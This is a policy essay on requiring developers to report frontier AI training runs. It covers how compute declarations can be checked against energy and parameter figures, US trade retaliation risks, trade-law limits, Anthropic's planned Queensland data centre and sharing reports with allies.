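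Energy figures can narrow the range. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on GB300 chips would use nearly 60 gigawatt-hours of electricity for computing, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Developers in the EU must already document the compute, training time and estimated energy used for their general-purpose models. The AI Office could compare those figures with the EU's energy database if it had access to the entries for individual sites. A data centre that reported using 20 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have hosted a run that used 60 that year. This check would not give early notice, but the prospect of it would make developers more careful about what they declared.

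The finished model provides another check. Training a large language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 60 trillion tokens, would need about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer had declared 4 × 10^25, evaluators could ask it to explain the difference. The formula works best for the first stage of training. It leaves out the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, evaluators must count just those. They could verify the number of parameters if they had access to the weights, but would have to rely on the developer's records for the number of tokens. The Commission's guidelines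 allow estimates based on a formula like this one or on the number of chips and how long they ran. A developer that had to submit both would find it harder to invent consistent figures.

Developer reports can also improve the facility register. If a developer names a site that is missing from the register, the operator has probably failed to file or found a gap in the definition. If three developers each say they control the same hall, at least one record is out of date. The register's staff would normally have to visit the site to find these errors.

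Comparing reports is least useful when one company owns the data centre, the chips and the model, because its divisions could all give the same false figure. A government would then depend more on inspections and whistleblowers. SB 53 already protects some staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. A duty to report training runs should come with similar protection for the engineers who schedule them, because they would be among the few people able to see that a report was wrong.

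## What would these duties cost in diplomacy, trade and investment?

Outside the United States, a duty to report large training runs would fall mostly on American companies. The US government has repeatedly threatened tariffs over foreign rules that affect those companies, and it could treat the duty as a trade barrier. So far its threats and penalties have concerned taxes, fines and rules for online platforms, and it appears never to have retaliated over a duty to report training runs. In Australia, developers have complained mainly about copyright. Local opposition there has stopped or delayed several data centres.

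Every frontier model comes from an American developer, with Chinese models some months behind (Merchant, *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, United States Studies Centre, Sydney, 2026). American cloud companies also account for most of the investment in Australian data centres. An Australian law that didn't mention nationality would therefore still apply mainly to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and to the American firms that rent them computers.

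The information is also sensitive. A foreign government that receives a report on a run's site, size and dates learns when an American company expects to have a stronger model and where its weights will be. US officials may not want even an ally to have this information. Merchant argues that before American developers train abroad, the US government will need to trust the host country not to use its legal power over the computers against American interests.

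### What the US government has done since 2025

Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Ten days later, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. It also covered foreign practices that could force American companies to jeopardise their intellectual property, and a company could argue that training reports fall into that category.

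The administration has acted on several disputes:

- **Canada.** Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025 over a digital services tax, which applies to the local revenue of large technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, although its parliamentary budget office had expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.
- **United Kingdom.** In December 2025, the US suspended a technology cooperation deal that the two countries had signed in September. Merchant explains that the deal depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, which made it easy to suspend as a punishment.
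- **European Union.** Also in December 2025, the State Department barred a former European commissioner and four other people from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

Other measures have been threats or the first steps towards tariffs. In August 2025, Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or platform regulations with tariffs and limits on chip exports. For a country that wants to host data centres, the threat to limit chip exports matters most. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that in June 2026 he also threatened European countries planning new digital taxes.

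On 24 July 2026, the day after the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules, Trump announced a trade investigation into the bloc (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Members of Congress had asked for an investigation that week, complaining about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The EU had by then required developers to give notice of large models for almost a year, but this duty was not the stated reason for the investigation.

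Trump's latest remarks are broader, but reports differ on an important word. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist" instead of "robust". "Globalist" fits the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and Trump's speech to the United Nations in September, in which he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

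If he said "globalist", he was probably talking about international regulation, which would leave allies more room for their own reporting laws. In both versions, he also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, which a company could cite when lobbying against a reporting duty. He also said in both that the technology's bad elements need careful management, which an allied government could cite to defend such a duty.

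### What trade agreements allow

Trade law is unlikely to prevent a well-drafted reporting duty. The Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement, in force since 2005, generally requires each country to treat the other's investors no worse than its own in similar circumstances. A duty on every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP would appear to meet that test. A condition imposed only on foreign investors would be harder to reconcile with the agreement, although it preserves Australia's right to screen investments.

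The agreement also lets each government require the other's investors to supply information about their investments "solely for informational or statistical purposes", provided it protects confidential business information. A notice of a planned run could fall under this provision if officials used it only to understand what was happening in the country, but the provision would help less if they used the notice to delay the run.

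If the United States complained, Australia could rely on the agreement's security exception. It allows a country to take measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, which leaves the judgement largely to the country itself. Only the US government could bring a case against Australia, because the agreement has no procedure for investors to bring claims against governments.

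The United Kingdom and the European Union have no comprehensive trade agreement with the United States, so the World Trade Organization's (WTO) rules on services matter more to them. Those rules have a narrower security exception, which mainly covers military supplies, nuclear materials, and wars or other emergencies in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that it could check whether such an emergency existed. A routine reporting duty in peacetime might therefore not qualify for the exception. But a government needs the exception only if its duty breaks another rule, and a duty that treats all companies alike probably would not.

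Some newer agreements, including the 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan, restrict governments from demanding a company's source code or algorithms as a condition of selling its software. A report listing dates, locations and planned compute would include neither. A law requiring developers to hand over their training code would be much easier to challenge, which is a good reason to keep the report short.

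The larger risk is Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs on countries whose practices it considers unreasonable, even if they break no agreement. The government uses it often. Superville and Binkley report that it was the basis for new tariffs on more than 60 countries in July 2026, in a dispute about goods made with forced labour. In November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2026) made Section 301 findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. Australia could therefore face tariffs over a reporting duty that complies with all its trade agreements.

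If the US objected, an ally imposing these duties would have a good political reply. The US export rule of November 2026 already makes data centres around the world investigate their customers, so American officials would find it awkward to argue that an ally may not ask who is using the computers on its own territory.

### Anthropic's plans in Australia

Australia shows how these pressures affect a country that wants both the investment and the information. In July 2026, newspapers reported that Anthropic was looking for about 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity there. 赵, in *Anthropic 斥资150亿美元赴澳“圈地” 1.4GW 算力，AI基建军备赛逃离美国本土瓶颈*, summarises the Australian Financial Review's account of a confidential tender, under which at least 1 GW would be in use by the end of 2027. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin puts the planned investment at up to US$15 billion and says Anthropic wanted to make Australia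 its largest training location after the United States.

Anthropic signed its first Australian lease on 16 September, at the planned Western Downs Digital Park in Queensland. The A$32 billion campus would have four buildings and a computing load of 1.44 GW, close to the 1.6 GW now operating across all of Australia's data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*). Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, gives 2.16 GW, which may include cooling and other equipment. With a 1.44 GW computing load of GB300 chips, the campus could perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days under the earlier assumptions for 8-bit training, or 24 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

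It is unclear whether anyone will train a frontier model there. The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) says that Anthropic will use the campus to run Claude, its existing model. Australian copyright law has no broad exception that lets developers train on copyrighted work without permission. The article also reports an OpenAI executive's warning that the company could not invest in Australian training centres under current law. Gilbert + Tobin cite Treasury briefing notes that describe Anthropic's investment in model development as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings".

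The campus is now on hold. At the end of November, Queensland told the local council to delay its decision by 60 business days (about 12 weeks) while the state finished a framework for judging how data centres affect electricity, water and local communities. Constantin adds that residents overwhelmingly opposed the project, and that the property company Goodman had scrapped a A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney in September after local opposition.

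### Would reporting conditions send projects elsewhere?

The case for caution starts from Australia's weak bargaining position. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues that "Australia needs AI companies more than AI companies need Australia" and that if Australia discourages data centres, companies will build them in countries with less interest in safety. Chips are scarce, so a developer that gave up on Queensland could send the same chips to a site overseas. Australia would then lose the investment, and its register would not cover the new site.

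The article makes this argument about copyright and opposition to data centres, and doesn't discuss reporting duties. It supports hosting partly because companies with a large presence would have more reason to work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Mallesons likewise predicts that computing capacity will move to places such as Singapore if Australia takes years to settle its copyright rules. Singapore's law on training data is more permissive, but the country is short of land and power, and it largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022.

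Merchant thinks Australia can bargain. American developers need electricity quickly, and new grid connections in Virginia, the largest American data centre market, take four to seven years. Australia has land, strong sunlight and a long record of hosting sensitive American facilities, including the Pine Gap intelligence base. Among the United States' closest intelligence partners, only Canada offers a similar combination of land and power. Merchant also argues that Americans have reason to trust Australia with training because it already places legal security duties on data centre operators.

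But Merchant concludes that computing sites do not yet give Australia the leverage it needs, and would do so only if the country became an early host of frontier training. As a place to run finished models, Australia competes with India and Japan. American cloud companies have committed about US$36 billion in India, about US$18 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, disputes the whole case for hosting. The Queenslander quotes him as seeing "absolutely no benefit" to national security in letting a foreign company train its models in Australia. He also thinks that data centre investment has given the companies leverage over the government, the reverse of what Merchant hopes for, and that they lobby Australia mainly to set a precedent for other countries. Walsh gives good reason to be wary of promises of influence,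 but his claim about security seems too strong, because the government can inspect a data centre in Australia but not one in Texas.

The Australian government rejects the idea that rules drive investors away. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, a July media release, says that mandatory standards will speed up approvals and give investors certainty. Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* adds that the world's largest AI companies are committed to the principles behind the standards. Both documents promote the policy, so they are weak evidence of its effect on investment. The timing of Anthropic's lease, signed two months after the announcement, is somewhat better evidence. However, the government had not settled the details by then, and the announced standards did not include a duty to report each training run.

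Whether the duty falls on data centres or developers would also affect where developers train their models. A developer could avoid a duty on Australian data centres by training in Canada, but to avoid a duty on every developer that sells models in Australia, it would have to withhold its models from the country. In June 2024, Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it delayed several AI features in the EU, most of which arrived the following spring. A threat to withhold models would be more credible in Australia because it is a much smaller market than the EU.

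### Paperwork is cheap, delay is expensive

The abandoned US quarterly reports were forecast to take each company about 330 hours a year. Even at US$500 an hour, that would cost US$165,000 a year, a negligible part of the budget for a campus like Western Downs. The cost would still be negligible if the forecast were ten times too low.

Delay costs far more. Anthropic pays SpaceX US$1.25 billion a month to rent computing capacity. If the Queensland campus were worth as much to it, Anthropic would lose about US$3.5 billion of computing in a 12-week delay. Making developers wait for permission before each run could therefore be expensive. A law could avoid that expense by only requiring them to notify the government and letting them start on schedule. The notice should not become an informal approval, with developers afraid to start until an official replies.

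Uncertainty about future duties could do some of the same damage. A lender might worry that a government would start with a two-page form and later demand model weights, inspections or a power to stop training. A developer can't move a campus once it is built, so it has reason to ask for assurances before it invests. Writing the report's contents and the limits on its use into the Act would reassure investors more than a minister's promise.

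### Passing reports to allies

A host country could usefully tell an ally the developer's name, the site, the planned compute and the dates of a training run. If Anthropic planned a large run in Queensland, Australia could use these details to help the UK's AI Security Institute schedule its tests and to warn American security agencies that an important set of weights would soon be overseas. Neither purpose would require sharing the training code or data.

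Sending register information abroad would generally need separate authority or the company's consent, so a new law could name the foreign agencies that may receive reports and limit how those agencies use them. Merchant suggests that Australia organise joint work on AI security among the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), with joint tests of openly released models in mind. The partners could use the same secure channels for training reports.

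A developer would first object that its reports could leak, and Australia's recent record supports this concern. The press has reported on Anthropic's confidential tender and on Treasury's internal notes about the company, and in September a leaked document on copyright reform reached the Senate. The infrastructure register has stronger secrecy rules than ordinary briefing notes, but each additional government that receives a report adds people who could leak it.

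An American developer might also worry about its own government. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Merchant also notes that the government has used coercive tools against its own frontier AI companies. A developer might be willing to tell the Australian government about a run but not want it to share the information with the US government. The developer would have little chance of keeping the information from US officials, because they can question an American company directly.

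Reciprocal reporting is a long way off. Australia could tell American officials about a training run in Queensland, but without a federal reporting duty, those officials might have no information about a run in Texas to share in return. A narrower exchange looks more realistic. The Commerce Department could tell an ally about licence applications under the November export rule for sites on the ally's territory, and the ally could provide facility information that helps the department check the applications.

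International tax reporting offers a model that could work later. Since 2016, multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million have had to file a single report on their profits and taxes in each country, normally with their home tax authority. That authority sends the report to the other countries where the group operates, which must keep it confidential. If the home country does not share the report, the others can demand a copy directly. A similar rule for training would let an American developer report once, to its own government, and would give allies a fallback while the United States has no reporting duty.

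Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could give allies a forum to negotiate these duties. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan in November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The disclosure part concerns risks and incidents, so it would not by itself reveal a training run that went to plan. The US government would also have to decide whether such an agreement was the "globalist" regulation that Trump opposes.

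### Rivals, friends and neutral rules

Applying the duty only to Chinese developers would miss almost every frontier run outside China and invite retaliation from China. The option may still tempt a government that worries mainly about China, and it would spare American companies. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, the day after the US government tightened its chip controls. Merchant estimates that China produces 98% of the world's gallium, which chip makers need.

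When Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China responded with heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and restrictions on other exports. The wine tariffs lasted until March 2024. A reporting duty is a much smaller provocation, and China might ignore it, but one that singled out Chinese companies would give China an obvious grievance. The 2015 trade agreement between the two countries also lets Chinese investors bring some discrimination claims directly against Australia.

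Rules based on nationality can be hard to apply, even to allies. When the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including Americans. Australians lost access too, although Australia is one of the closest US allies.

A neutral duty avoids that problem but will still draw objections. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to companies above certain sizes, whatever their nationality, yet five of the first six companies it covered were American, and US politicians call it discriminatory. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also cover mostly American companies. Exempting them would remove nearly all the runs worth reporting, and could also breach the WTO rule against favouring one member's service companies over another's.

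Governments can make the duty easier for friendly companies to meet. American developers that plan to sell a large model in Europe must already notify the European Commission. Australia or the United Kingdom could accept a copy of that notice, with the dates and location of the training run added, and ask for a separate form only from developers that had not notified the Commission.
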